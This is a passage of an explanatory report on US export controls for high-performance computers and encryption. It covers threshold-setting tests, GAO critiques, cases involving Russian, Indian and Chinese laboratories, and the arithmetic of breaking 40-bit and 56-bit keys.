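In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American manufacturers and trade associations, asked the government to raise the limit again. President Bush announced the increase the following January. His report to Congress named ten companies and predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors, rated at almost 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002.

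GAO contacted all ten companies and found that only Unisys was producing such a server in May 2002. Others did not plan to sell one until 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because they saw little software or demand for it. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first three months of the year. The Commerce Department could have tested the industry's prediction with a formal study of foreign availability, but senior officials said they lacked the resources for one.

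There was little sign that the old threshold was blocking much trade. In 2001, exporters applied for 16 licenses for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and Commerce approved 15, six of them for China. The Defense Department said Japan sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year.

GAO also objected that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS had military uses, since they could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing requirements. The President had told Congress that fast computers were of little value to countries without the experience to use them, but he had not discussed China and Russia, which had that experience. An April 2001 Energy Department study had found that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. GAO said the decision rested on weak analysis and appeared premature,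 and suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance with the 1998 act before any further change.

The three departments replied differently:

- Commerce rejected the criticism. It said that it had consulted industry, other agencies and foreign governments, and that controls had to take account of cheap processors and clusters even if the new servers were late. It also pointed out that the 1998 act itself required the use of MTOPS, which GAO had criticized as outdated.
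- State accepted that the analysis had gaps, but thought that they didn't alter the main finding, that high-performance computers were no longer controllable. Nuclear weapons design did not need massive real-time processing, it argued, and a country could do most such work on uncontrolled computers in slightly more time.
- Defense did not dispute any particular finding. It said that it was already reviewing the controls and looking for a better measure of performance.

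GAO was plainly right about the forecast. It also had a good case that the President had not supplied the analysis the law required. The State Department's argument about clusters has some merit on the separate question of whether the increase did any harm. But the clusters GAO had described in 2000 reached 70,000 MTOPS, below the 85,000 threshold already in force. To justify 190,000 on these grounds, officials needed evidence of larger clusters, and GAO found no such analysis in the report to Congress.

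The United States had also raised its threshold without its partners. The Wassenaar Arrangement's common threshold was still 28,000 MTOPS, and GAO warned that acting alone could make later agreements harder. Commerce answered that most members wanted to remove computers from the list altogether and that the United States had resisted. The members agreed to raise their threshold to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002, so GAO's concern on this point seems to have been exaggerated.

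### The threshold that remains

In 2006 the government replaced its MTOPS limit with a more permissive speed threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). GAO found that 28 of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002 would now need no license and carry no conditions, even for buyers in China or Russia. The Defense Department said it was impractical to analyze every military use of computers that changed so quickly.

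Later increases took the threshold to 29 WT and then, on March 14, 2023, to 70 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) gives a reason similar to those given in 2002. Manufacturers in Wassenaar countries were selling servers with room for 32 processors, which would soon exceed 29 WT with the latest chips. Banks, hospitals and genetic researchers wanted these servers for large databases. The threshold had risen 93-fold in 17 years, doubling about every two years and seven months, much more slowly than in the 1990s.

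The 1998 act still governed the change, so the Secretary of Commerce sent Congress a report on January 13, 2023, and waited the required 60 days. The department expected the number of license applications to stay the same, because the increase only kept up with improvements in hardware.

Tier 3 also remains, and still contains China, India and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules include a standing license exception for shipping computers above the threshold to Tier 1 countries, subject to restrictions on their use, but the exception covers no computers going to Tier 3. When the Wassenaar members chose 70 WT, they expected to have to raise it again after only a few years.

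## When can a limit on computer speed work at all?

In their 1995 study, Goodman and colleagues had offered the government a test based on both whether faster machines were about to go on sale and what military work a threshold could still hinder.

They started from three premises. First, there are important military problems that a country cannot solve, or can solve only badly, without fast computers. Second, some country of concern has the scientists and the military capacity to work on such problems. Third, the computers have features that make control practical. A government has no reason for the policy unless the first two premises hold, and it cannot carry the policy out unless the third does.

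These premises lead to two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern can get regardless of the controls. The upper bound is the lowest speed sufficient for an important military task that computers at the lower bound can't already handle. A sensible threshold lies between the two, if there is a gap, because a lower one would burden exporters while keeping few computers from anyone, and a higher one would exempt machines that could do the work officials want to prevent.

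### What makes a computer uncontrollable

Goodman and colleagues called a computer controllable if officials and manufacturers could regulate its export and use with a tolerable amount of time, effort and money. They accepted that this was a matter of degree and partly of opinion, since people who fear a sale more will accept spending more of each to prevent it. Even imperfect controls were effective if a country had to pay much more, wait longer, manage without the manufacturer's help or run a high risk of discovery.

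The authors considered six features in particular.

| Feature | Why it affects control |
|---|---|
| Size | Small machines are easy to move and need no special cooling or power supply |
| Age | Owners resell old machines, and the manufacturer loses track of them. One maker said that customers removed half of its systems within four years |
| Ease of upgrading | A buyer can import a machine below the threshold and add processors without the maker's staff |
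| Number in use | Companies' estimates of when tracking becomes difficult ran from about 200 machines to several thousand |
| Sales through dealers | No single company follows the machine from the factory to the user |
| Price of the smallest version | Below about $500,000, many universities and company departments can afford one, so the market is much larger |

In mid-1995 the fastest machines the authors considered uncontrollable were the Silicon Graphics Challenge series and the Cray CS6400, both multiprocessor servers. A Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge with two processors had cost $128,000 the year before, and one with the full 18 had cost $1.2 million. The Cray had room for 64 processors, and its owner could add them without switching the machine off. Both manufacturers were confident that they knew where nearly all their machines were, but they could not know how many processors each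 one now contained.

The study treated such servers as uncontrollable only about two years after they went on sale, to allow time for enough machines to accumulate and a second-hand market to develop. Servers introduced in 1995 therefore determined the lower bound for 1997, which made a short forecast possible. The study acknowledged that the delay might be only a year for some models.

Countries of concern could also build their own computers. India introduced the Param 8600, which used 64 commercially available processors, in 1992, after its scientists became frustrated with the price of foreign supercomputers and the restrictions on their use. But by 1995 Western servers had overtaken the Indian, Chinese and Russian machines, so the lower bound depended mainly on what American companies were selling.

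The authors did not count clusters toward the lower bound for the threshold, although they agreed that nobody could control the parts. In one experiment, researchers ran a weather model on a cluster of up to 16 IBM workstations, each rated at about 40 MTOPS. The cluster was four times slower than a single-processor Cray rated at 500 MTOPS, and using more than eight workstations helped little. A threshold based on the combined speed of clusters would have removed controls on single machines that were much more useful for such work.

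### The estimates

Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and used about 4,200 in their detailed analysis. They expected the bound to reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The upper bound was harder to estimate because engineers, who usually ask for faster computers, had to name the slowest one that would do. That minimum could be far below the speed of the machine in use. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a computer rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior computational scientists thought 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. The minimum also depends on how long the user can wait. An aircraft designer with a slow computer mostly loses time, whereas a ship's crew needs to detect an incoming missile within seconds.

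More than two-thirds of the conventional weapons programs for which the authors had data could run on computers below the lower bound. The authors also concluded that code-breaking no longer justified a threshold, because it was so well suited to clusters. Above the lower bound, they found two groups of applications, starting at about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. The first group included the processing of some radar images and a shipboard infrared system for detecting cruise missiles, for which a 7,400 MTOPS computer might just suffice. The second included military weather forecasting. A workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global weather model at 120-kilometer resolution, but a tactical model at 45-kilometer resolution needed more than 10,000 MTOPS.

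The table compares these groups with the forecast. Its last row uses the authors' estimate that some work on acoustic sensors and target recognition needed at least 20,000 MTOPS.

| Date | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Next group of applications starts at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 1.67 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 1.46 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000 | 1.32 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | 20,000 | Under 1.25 |

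Every row has a gap, but only because the upper bound moves to a new group of applications each time the lower bound overtakes the old one. By 1997 the government would have to give up much of the 7,000 group, and by 2000 the weather models too.

### Placing the 1996 thresholds

For example, the government chose a threshold of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries, effective January 1996. This was 46 percent above the 1996 lower bound and right at the upper bound. The paper's figures supported a number near 7,000, because a threshold at that level left out very few applications that a threshold of 4,000 would have protected. A threshold of 5,000 would also have passed the test in 1996, but with almost no margin.

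A year later the forecast lower bound was 7,600, so the civilian threshold was now below it. The government still kept that threshold until mid-1999. Goodman and colleagues had recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

For military buyers the government chose 2,000 MTOPS, less than half the lower bound, so this threshold failed the test from the start. Officials told GAO that they had wanted to be conservative, but they had no documents explaining the number. By the authors' reasoning, a refusal placed little extra burden on a weapons laboratory when the machine was so far below the lower bound, though officials could have argued that it still forced the laboratory to buy through an intermediary and do without the maker's support.

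### Why the gap closes

A given problem does not come to need a faster computer over time. If a 7,000 MTOPS machine can run a certain radar program today, it can still run it in ten years, and better methods may let a slower machine do the same. Meanwhile the lower bound keeps rising. If it doubles every D years, the time before it reaches an application is

years left = D × log₂(speed the application needs ÷ lower bound today)

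The study's figures for 1995 and 1997 imply that D, the time the lower bound takes to double, is about two years and four months. At that rate, the lower bound would rise from 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995 to 7,000 in 1.7 years, 10,000 in 2.9 years and 20,000 in 5.3 years. An application that needs twice the speed of another therefore stays out of reach for only about two years and four months longer.

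Some applications could keep the gap open for longer. Work that does not divide well among processors gains little from cheap parallel machines. For example, engineers modeling the turbulent flow of water around submarines used a Cray rated at 21,125 MTOPS, and no other system could do the job adequately. Computers for ships and aircraft also have to be small and light and use little power. One planned drone needed about 80,000 MTOPS on board to process its radar images, and a cluster of workstations would not have fit.

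Users also take on larger problems when they get faster machines. Military forecasters hoped to produce ten-day forecasts routinely at a resolution of up to 5 kilometers, on a computer rated at well over 100,000 MTOPS. The authors expected such demands to continue and to come mostly from military operations rather than weapons design.

For a threshold to work, demanding applications must exist and the fastest computers must be controllable. In June 1995, at least 250 of the world's 500 most powerful computer installations were above the lower bound for a threshold. The largest cost more than $10 million each and sold in the tens at most, so manufacturers could keep track of them. The study warned that the range of possible thresholds could disappear if manufacturers began building their fastest machines from uncontrollable parts.

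Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". There were many military applications, but it had become hard to find any that were extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

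### GAO's criticisms and the replies

The 1995 study was a key element in the government's decision to raise the thresholds, but in September 1998 GAO reported that the study had two significant limitations. First, it presented no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. It gave only vague cutoffs for its six features and did not calculate the cost of tracking the machines. Second, it described only American military uses of fast computers, although the government had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do.

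GAO also doubted that foreign suppliers made the controls pointless, because American companies dominated the market. It asked the agencies for cases in which a country of concern had upgraded an American computer in violation of the rules, and they provided none.

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999) records testimony from a hearing held the day the review came out. Senator Thad Cochran asked whether a computer could count as uncontrollable simply because government and industry were unwilling to pay for controls. Harold Johnson of GAO agreed that the study's definition could be read that way. He thought the authors should have given figures for the cost of control and compared it with the risk.

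William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, replied that the study was a forecast and that the market had since confirmed it. Manufacturers had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand rated between 5,000 and 10,000. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering computers for sale, many rated above 2,000 MTOPS. He also argued that China might need only four, five or perhaps ten machines for much of its weapons work, so foreign manufacturers did not have to match American ones in quantity.

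Reinsch did not think the United States could keep weapons organizations from secretly obtaining computers much below 10,000 MTOPS. The 1995 study's growth rate gives a lower bound of about 11,000 MTOPS for the month he spoke. The figures are close, but he was relying partly on the same authors' work, so this is not independent confirmation.

According to GAO's testimony, the Stanford authors thought they had enough evidence about the market but were less sure how precise their definition of "uncontrollable" was. The principal author said the government did not systematically collect the data needed to assess countries of concern, and GAO accepted that the authors could not have done that part of the work without it.

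The Defense Department said that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. GAO examined all four sources that officials identified and found that the study was the only one the officials cited consistently.

Reinsch's sales figures support the study's description of the market. They show that tracking thousands of machines would be expensive, but not that the expense would exceed the harm from not tracking them. GAO found no illegal upgrades, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because embassy staff carried out most inspections of exported computers and many lacked the expertise to tell whether someone had added processors.

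GAO's criticism about countries of concern is a more serious problem for the test. The authors based the upper bound on American practice, but a country with different methods or lower standards might need less speed. They had also noted that scientists with poor hardware sometimes compensate with better algorithms. If Chinese engineers could do useful radar work at 6,000 MTOPS, for example, a threshold of 7,000 was too high.

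### The test for any threshold

The same test applies to thresholds on other products. A threshold T can work if

L ≤ T < U

L is the highest level the target can reach despite the control, by buying elsewhere, building its own product, smuggling, or combining and upgrading freely available products. U is the lowest level above L at which the target could do something the government wants to prevent. For encryption, L would be the longest key in products that foreigners could get anyway, and U would be the shortest key that American code-breakers could not defeat.

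The inequality has to hold until the next review, so a government needs to forecast L as well as know its current value. To estimate L, it has to decide how much it will spend on enforcement. U depends on the target country's skills, data and equipment, and a country without these may gain nothing from a product above the threshold.

L can also differ between uses. Clusters raised it for code-breaking well before they raised it for weather forecasting, and a single number cannot reflect both. If no value of T fits between the bounds for a particular use, the government has to give up on preventing that use or find something else to control.

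## Did the computer controls hold back any weapons program?

A threshold that lasts only two or three years can still be worthwhile if it delays a weapon for that long. The American limits may therefore have done some good, even though ordinary computers quickly overtook them. To judge whether they did, we would need to know what they prevented Russian, Indian and Chinese weapons designers from doing, and for how long. The public evidence is thin, and much of it comes from people who were arguing for or against the controls.

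### The case for the controls

The House Select Committee made the case most fully in the computer chapter of its 1999 report, known as the Cox Report. The committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, and that recent American workstations had greatly increased its computing power. By its count, China might have received 603 American computers above 2,000 MTOPS since 1996.

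The argument depends heavily on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. Under a test ban, a designer can check a simulation only by simulating past tests and comparing the results with what happened. The more a new warhead differs from those already tested, the less useful this check is.

A two-dimensional simulation, which models a slice through the weapon, may be enough for small changes to a tested design. New warheads, major changes and the effects of aging require a three-dimensional simulation, which the committee estimated would need a million MTOPS or more. Its estimates for different kinds of program, in MTOPS, were as follows.

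| | Rudimentary weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced and aging weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| With test data | 200–400 | 200–400 | 400–10,000 |
| With some test data | 400–1,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 4,000–1,000,000 |
| Without test data | 400–4,000 | 4,000–10,000 | Over 1,000,000 |

For an advanced weapon, a country with full test data might need only 400 MTOPS, while one with none might need 2,500 times as much. The committee did not know how much data China had for its newest weapons, so it listed China in all three rows of the last column. It put China in the top row only on the assumption that China had obtained American or Russian test codes.

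This uncertainty weakens the case. The fastest American computers that China had imported by then were rated at about 10,000 MTOPS, a hundredth of what the three-dimensional work required. They could run two-dimensional models. The committee thought they might also help China use warhead designs it had stolen from the United States, but conceded that their "precise utility" was unclear. It also had little information about how Chinese organizations used their computers. It inferred its finding largely from China's military aims, its purchases and American practice.

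### The case against

In 1990 Jack Worlton, a computing consultant, wrote a report on what he called myths about high-performance computers and nuclear weapons. He argued that designers had made nuclear weapons with modest computers. If he was right, withholding fast computers makes weapons design less convenient but does not stop a country from building a bomb.

The first atomic weapons were designed with slide rules, which supports his point. The Cox Report's own table lists 200 to 400 MTOPS as the requirement for rudimentary weapons where test data exist, about the speed of a fast desktop workstation in 1992. GAO officials told a Senate hearing in March 2001 that nuclear weapons design "can be done at fairly low levels". Citing the Energy Department, they said computers of 6,000 or 7,000 MTOPS could help China design new warheads. Machines near the new threshold of 85,000 MTOPS were more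 useful for maintaining a stockpile without tests.

Worlton's argument applies less to a country that has stopped testing. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, so its designers could use experiments to correct their computers' errors. Designers who cannot test need better simulations, though it was unclear how far even those could replace tests. In October 1999, an expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Supercomputers Central to Nuke Test Ban’s Failure* said that the American laboratories were modifying and certifying warheads by simulation alone, but that nobody yet knew whether they could design new ones that way.

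A country that was refused a fast computer could also work around the refusal. The House Select Committee summarized a 1995 estimate by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon. The institute expected that by 1996 users would be able to connect machines with a combined rating of 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS and get roughly the performance of a single 20,000 MTOPS computer on one problem or a narrow set of problems. The programming would take six months to a year, and the result would be awkward to use. Users who could not manage this would run the program for longer or in less detail.

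This is a rare attempt to quantify the delay, and it suggests that a refusal delayed a competent user by months rather than many years. However, the institute could offer little evidence for the estimate. It had convened a group of specialists but kept no documents from their meetings, and it supported its conclusions with four articles.

### Chelyabinsk-70

Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories first tried to buy American computers openly. In the fall of 1995, two manufacturers applied for licenses to sell computers to Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, the best-known of these laboratories. According to press reports that GAO cited in April 1997 testimony, the manufacturers were Convex and IBM, and the stated purpose was to monitor pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere. In the summer of 1996, the Russian Minister of Atomic Energy also asked to discuss buying a Convex SPP 2000, a newer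 model that could reach 22,275 MTOPS with all 64 processors. He said this machine would help maintain Russia's nuclear stockpile and the others would do civilian work.

The Commerce Department returned the applications "without action" because it had too little information about how the laboratories would use the computers. This blocked the sales without formally refusing them. In December 1996 the State Department told the Russian ministry that the applications were inconsistent with American export policy.

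By then Chelyabinsk-70 had found another seller. The Arms Control Association reported that Silicon Graphics had sent it four servers, worth a total of $650,000, in September without a license. Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had shipped them on the understanding that they were for environmental research. One of its vice presidents said the company had not known the site was nuclear. But the Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* notes that the Commerce Department's 1995 guide for exporters gave the site's product line as "development of nuclear weapons".

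The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a customer was civilian. Press reports cited by Johnston rated the computers at about 4,500 MTOPS. At that speed, Silicon Graphics needed a license to sell to a weapons laboratory but not to a civilian institute, so an exporter that misjudged its customer could supply a weapons laboratory without seeking a license. The government learned of the sale after the fact, and the Russian minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced it in February 1997. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, told Congress that without this boast the United States would probably not have known.

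Silicon Graphics later pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay a $1 million fine, according to FreightWaves' *California Shipper Fined $1 Million for Illegal Computer Exports*. It paid another $182,000 to settle related charges, some over exports to other countries. An IBM subsidiary received the maximum fine of $8.5 million for sales to Arzamas-16, which had obtained its machine through a purchase in Europe. After the sale to Chelyabinsk-70, the US government published a list of restricted Russian laboratories, according to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster.

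Before these purchases, GAO thought it unlikely that Russian military and nuclear weapons laboratories had any computer above about 3,500 MTOPS. Linking the new computers at Chelyabinsk-70 would give the laboratory about 9,000 MTOPS, and other purchases could raise this to 14,000. Mikhailov said that the new machines were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. If he was referring to the linked system's 9,000 MTOPS, the fastest earlier machine was rated at only about 900.

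The controls, or Russia's lack of money, therefore left the laboratories with slow computers until 1996. When the laboratories tried to buy better ones, licensing delayed them by about a year and may have kept them from getting the fastest model. Russia responded by buying from companies that had not asked for a license, rather than by building an equivalent.

The effect on Russia's weapons is much less certain. Russia had extensive test data, and the Cox Report estimated that a country with such data would need 400 to 10,000 MTOPS for advanced weapons. The purchases would have raised Chelyabinsk-70's computing speed from the lower part of that range to near the top. Russian officials said they would use the computers to confirm that existing weapons were reliable, while American critics feared they would use them to design new ones. Neither claim identifies work that the laboratory could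 not have done without the computers.

### India and the PARAM

In 1990 Cray applied for a license to sell India a supercomputer. The Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb* warned that supercomputers could help India threaten all of China sooner with missiles carrying hydrogen bombs. A 1990 article in The Washington Post accused a small group of officials of trying to reverse President Reagan's policy by selling the machines to Brazil, Israel and India.

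The Cray deal collapsed in 1993. Johnston writes that the review had lasted four years, although the dates he gives suggest about three. By then India had its own PARAM supercomputers and was marketing its technology in competition with Cray.

An official of the US Chamber of Commerce called the case "a horror story". In the industry's view, the government had lost Cray a sale and given it a competitor. Supporters of the controls replied that the four-year delay had postponed India's covert nuclear weapons development. They added that no foreign rival had taken Cray's sale, because India would not have had to build its own computer if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere.

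Both sides may be right about the computer, since a country can lose time and still end up with a computer industry. But the claim about weapons rests on an interview with an unnamed American official, and on the assumption that a delay in getting a computer also delayed the bomb. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Showing that the refusal held back its weapons program would require evidence that its designers were waiting for calculations rather than for nuclear material, engineering or a political decision.

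The evidence that denial encouraged domestic production is better for India than for Russia, because the restrictions were one of the frustrations that led to the PARAM. Price was another, so Indian scientists might have built their own machines anyway. The PARAM still relied on commercial processors, so it did not make India independent of foreign technology. In 1998 GAO reported that officials still believed Indian, Russian and Chinese computers had limited capabilities.

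### China's own supercomputers

China had less reason than India to build its own machines in the 1990s, because its civilian organizations could import American ones of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. The House Select Committee found that China had no real domestic high-performance computer industry. Yet in 1997 Chinese engineers unveiled the Galaxy III, which was rated at 10,000 MTOPS and used Western microprocessors. The threshold did not stop China from having a computer that fast, but it may have limited how many it had, since Chinese manufacturers could not mass-produce such machines at a reasonable cost. China's application software was further behind than its hardware, and limiting computer speed did not directly restrict software.

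The million MTOPS needed for three-dimensional warhead simulation remained unavailable for longer. By 2004, a typical new desktop computer was rated at around 10,000 MTOPS, so a hundred of them had a combined rating of about a million. A cluster of desktops would have run a warhead simulation much more slowly than that rating implies, but Chinese designers who lacked only hardware could probably have assembled enough of it by the mid to late 2000s. This suggests that the controls could have delayed such work by several years at most, and only if the designers already had the software and test data to use a faster machine.

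In 2015 the United States restricted Chinese supercomputing again, this time by limiting sales to named institutions, whatever the speed of the item. China then had the world's fastest computer, the Tianhe-2, which the National University of Defense Technology had built with Intel processors. The Commerce Department added the university and three supercomputing centers to its list of restricted buyers because it believed they used the Tianhe computers for nuclear explosive activities. The restriction prevented Intel from supplying chips for a planned upgrade.

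In June 2016 another Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, replaced the Tianhe-2 at the top of the Top500 list. It ran the standard Linpack test at 93 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 34 quadrillion for the Tianhe-2, and it used Chinese-designed processors. China had begun replacing American chips well before the restriction, so the TaihuLight doesn't prove that the restriction backfired, as some people claimed. An earlier Sunway machine had used Chinese processors in 2011, and engineers could not have designed a new processor and built a computer of the TaihuLight's size in the little more than a year after the restriction.

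The restriction had a more visible effect on the Tianhe-2. Its upgraded version entered the Top500 list only in 2018, with Chinese accelerator chips in place of Intel's. The restriction therefore probably delayed one machine by two or three years and gave Chinese chip designers a guaranteed customer. China as a whole probably had enough computing power in the meantime, because the TaihuLight was running, but the university's own researchers may have been short of it.

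### What checks after shipment could show

Inspections mostly did not show whether exported computers were used for weapons work. GAO found in 1998 that a check after shipment verified where a computer was, but not how its owner used it. Officials at the American weapons laboratories said that a computer's use was easy to conceal. An inspector could in principle reconstruct the use from data inside the machine, but the House Select Committee noted that this was expensive and intrusive and required sophisticated analysis.

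The government could attach up to 36 conditions to an export license, including daily inspection of usage logs and quarterly audits by an independent consultant. But Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did not monitor any computers remotely. They regarded compliance as the exporter's responsibility.

China had resisted checks since the early 1980s, citing its sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to cooperate, but on terms that the committee called "wholly inadequate":

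- China treated American requests for a check as non-binding.
- A Chinese ministry carried out the check, and American officials could attend only if invited. (A Commerce official said that the American commercial attaché was present.)
- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

By November 12, 1998, officials had completed one check under the agreement, and another was pending. The agreement did not cover computers that had arrived earlier. Officials also would not check machines of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS that civilians had bought without a license, and these machines made up most of the trade.

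One inquiry did lead to a computer's return. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems machine to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The machine changed hands before delivery and went to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute" in March 1997. A Commerce official asked the US embassy in Beijing about this institute, and Sun began trying to get the computer back. The Chinese trade ministry eventually said that no such institute existed and that the buyer was a company with military ties. The computer returned to the United States in November 1997. The committee's account includes no evidence of what the buyer ran on it during those roughly eight months.

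In 1994, engineers were in the advanced stages of developing several tools that could have monitored use more directly, including an operating system that ran only approved programs, a sealed recorder like those in aircraft, and software that stopped the computer unless the manufacturer renewed it. None had proved to be cheap, sensitive enough to detect most illegal use and hard to defeat. A 1996 RAND study described tags that could report an item's location by satellite. According to the study, all sellers of a technology would have to use the tags, or buyers would choose untagged products.

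### An effect that nobody measured

The number of blocked sales comes closest to measuring what the controls prevented. Between January 1992 and September 1997, Commerce rejected 100 license applications for exports to China, worth $11.8 million in total. The applications averaged about $118,000, so most of the machines were probably not large supercomputers. Between February 1998 and September 2000, exporters gave more than 3,700 notices of planned sales to Tier 3 countries. The GAO officials at the 2001 hearing testified that 204 of these sales then required a license and that the government did not approve 165 of them. It denied 12 applications and returned the other 153 without action.

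These figures show that the notice procedure caught sales that would otherwise have gone ahead. The figures don't show what the buyers wanted to do with the computers or whether they later found another supplier. GAO said it could not assess the significance of the blocked sales, partly because nobody had analyzed how such exports would affect national security.

Officials had several opportunities to do this analysis. The Defense Department made no threat assessment before the 1996 relaxation because, according to a former official, nobody had asked it to. It later began studying how countries of concern could use fast computers, but had not finished when GAO reported in September 1998. The President's July 1999 report to Congress was supposed to assess the effect of newly permitted exports on national security, but GAO found that it instead discussed the economic importance of the American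 computer industry. The Energy Department and the Central Intelligence Agency began studying the exports that spring but had not finished by November.

The Energy Department had examined what fast computers could contribute to foreign nuclear programs, but that potential contribution doesn't show whether the controls delayed any of those programs. There was no comparable estimate outside the nuclear field.

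In February 2000, GAO reported that the executive branch had not clearly stated which national security interests it meant to protect by controlling exports of computers at particular speeds. Officials had therefore set no goal, such as keeping a given kind of warhead simulation out of reach for three years, against which to judge the controls.

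## How were the 40-bit and 56-bit encryption limits set, and how were they broken?

Limits on key length were much easier to test than limits on computing speed, because anyone with enough computers could search for a key of the permitted length and time the search. Outsiders could not easily find out whether the speed limits had slowed a foreign weapons laboratory's work. Students, volunteers and a nonprofit ran such key searches in public between 1995 and 1999, while the US government raised its general limit from 40 bits to 56.

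### The 40-bit agreement of 1992

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also reviewed requests to export encryption and routinely opposed them. Representative Mel Levine of California introduced a bill to let companies export any encryption program already on the market. The NSA then accepted a compromise, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). On July 17, 1992, the Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group.

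The agreement made it easier to export mass-market software that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys of up to 40 bits. Both ciphers were trade secrets of RSA Data Security, a California company. The State Department still barred the export of mass-market programs that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data. Industry officials could meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser limits.

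The 40-bit limit was negotiated. Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption* that it was the longest key the NSA would accept. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that it can hardly have pleased either side. A 40-bit key was too weak to protect product plans or personnel records for as long as they mattered. But even weak encryption, if used on just a few percent of the world's messages, would have seriously interfered with the NSA's selection of messages to record, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to assess each one.

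People disagreed about how long it would take to break a 40-bit key. Garfinkel estimated one year for a computer running 100 million instructions per second, while an executive at the computer maker NeXT said a few hundred of its workstations could do it in a day. Diffie and Landau estimated about a month for a 1992 personal computer. That estimate seems too short, since the best workstations in a 1995 search would each have needed about a year to try every key. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, expected the main threat to come from engineers using their companies' computers at night without permission.

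### 56 bits, with and without key recovery

The Clinton administration offered to let companies export products with longer keys if they agreed to build in key recovery, which lets officials with legal authority read a user's encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (December 30, 1996) allowed a company to export 56-bit products without key recovery until December 31, 1998, if it submitted a satisfactory plan to develop or sell products that had it. The company had to renew its permission every six months, and renewal depended on meeting the plan's milestones.

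Companies that made no such promise could still get a seven-day review for 40-bit mass-market software. Most other encryption products needed individual licenses. When encryption moved to the Commerce Department, Clinton's order exempted it from the rules on foreign availability, one of the department's usual safeguards for exporters.

The administration abandoned the exchange before the two years were over. On September 16, 1998, the White House announced in *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) that companies could export 56-bit products without a key-recovery plan. Two months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil-liberties nonprofit, had found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The official reasons for the change were electronic commerce, law enforcement, national security and privacy, though the timing suggests a connection to the EFF's result.

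The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) put the change into effect on December 31. Exporters could send most 56-bit products, after a technical review, to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. They could upgrade mass-market software from 40 to 56 bits without a new review if the 40-bit version had already passed one. The rule also removed the key-length limit for foreign subsidiaries of American companies almost everywhere, and for insurers, medical organizations and online merchants in approved countries. Banks in those countries had gained the same treatment in September.

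That December the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a higher limit of 64 bits for mass-market products. Diffie and Landau call this a coup for the Clinton administration, although it freed products that the United States still controlled. Several member countries had not restricted encryption exports before, and the agreement implied that they would now control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. The United States adopted the 64-bit limit in January 2000 (Federal Register 2000), and in June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended mass-market treatment to products with longer keys.

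### The arithmetic of trying every key

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so

time to try every key = 2ⁿ ÷ keys tested per second

There are about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys, 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many as the 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. A machine that tests 90 billion keys per second, roughly the speed of EFF's, can try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in a little over nine days. At the same speed, testing every 64-bit key would take six and a half years, and every 128-bit key about 120 quintillion years.

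On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of the possible keys. Any single search can be lucky or unlucky, so it is fairer to compare two attacks by how long each would take to try every key than by how long each one took.

Key searches also suit clusters, because each computer can take its own range of keys. Twice as many computers finish in half the time.

### Breaking 40 bits

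In July 1995 Hal Finney, a member of the cypherpunks, an online group of cryptography enthusiasts, posted a recording of an encrypted web purchase and challenged others to decrypt it. The purchase was made in Netscape's browser using the exportable version of SSL, a protocol that protects web traffic. This version kept only 40 bits of the key secret.

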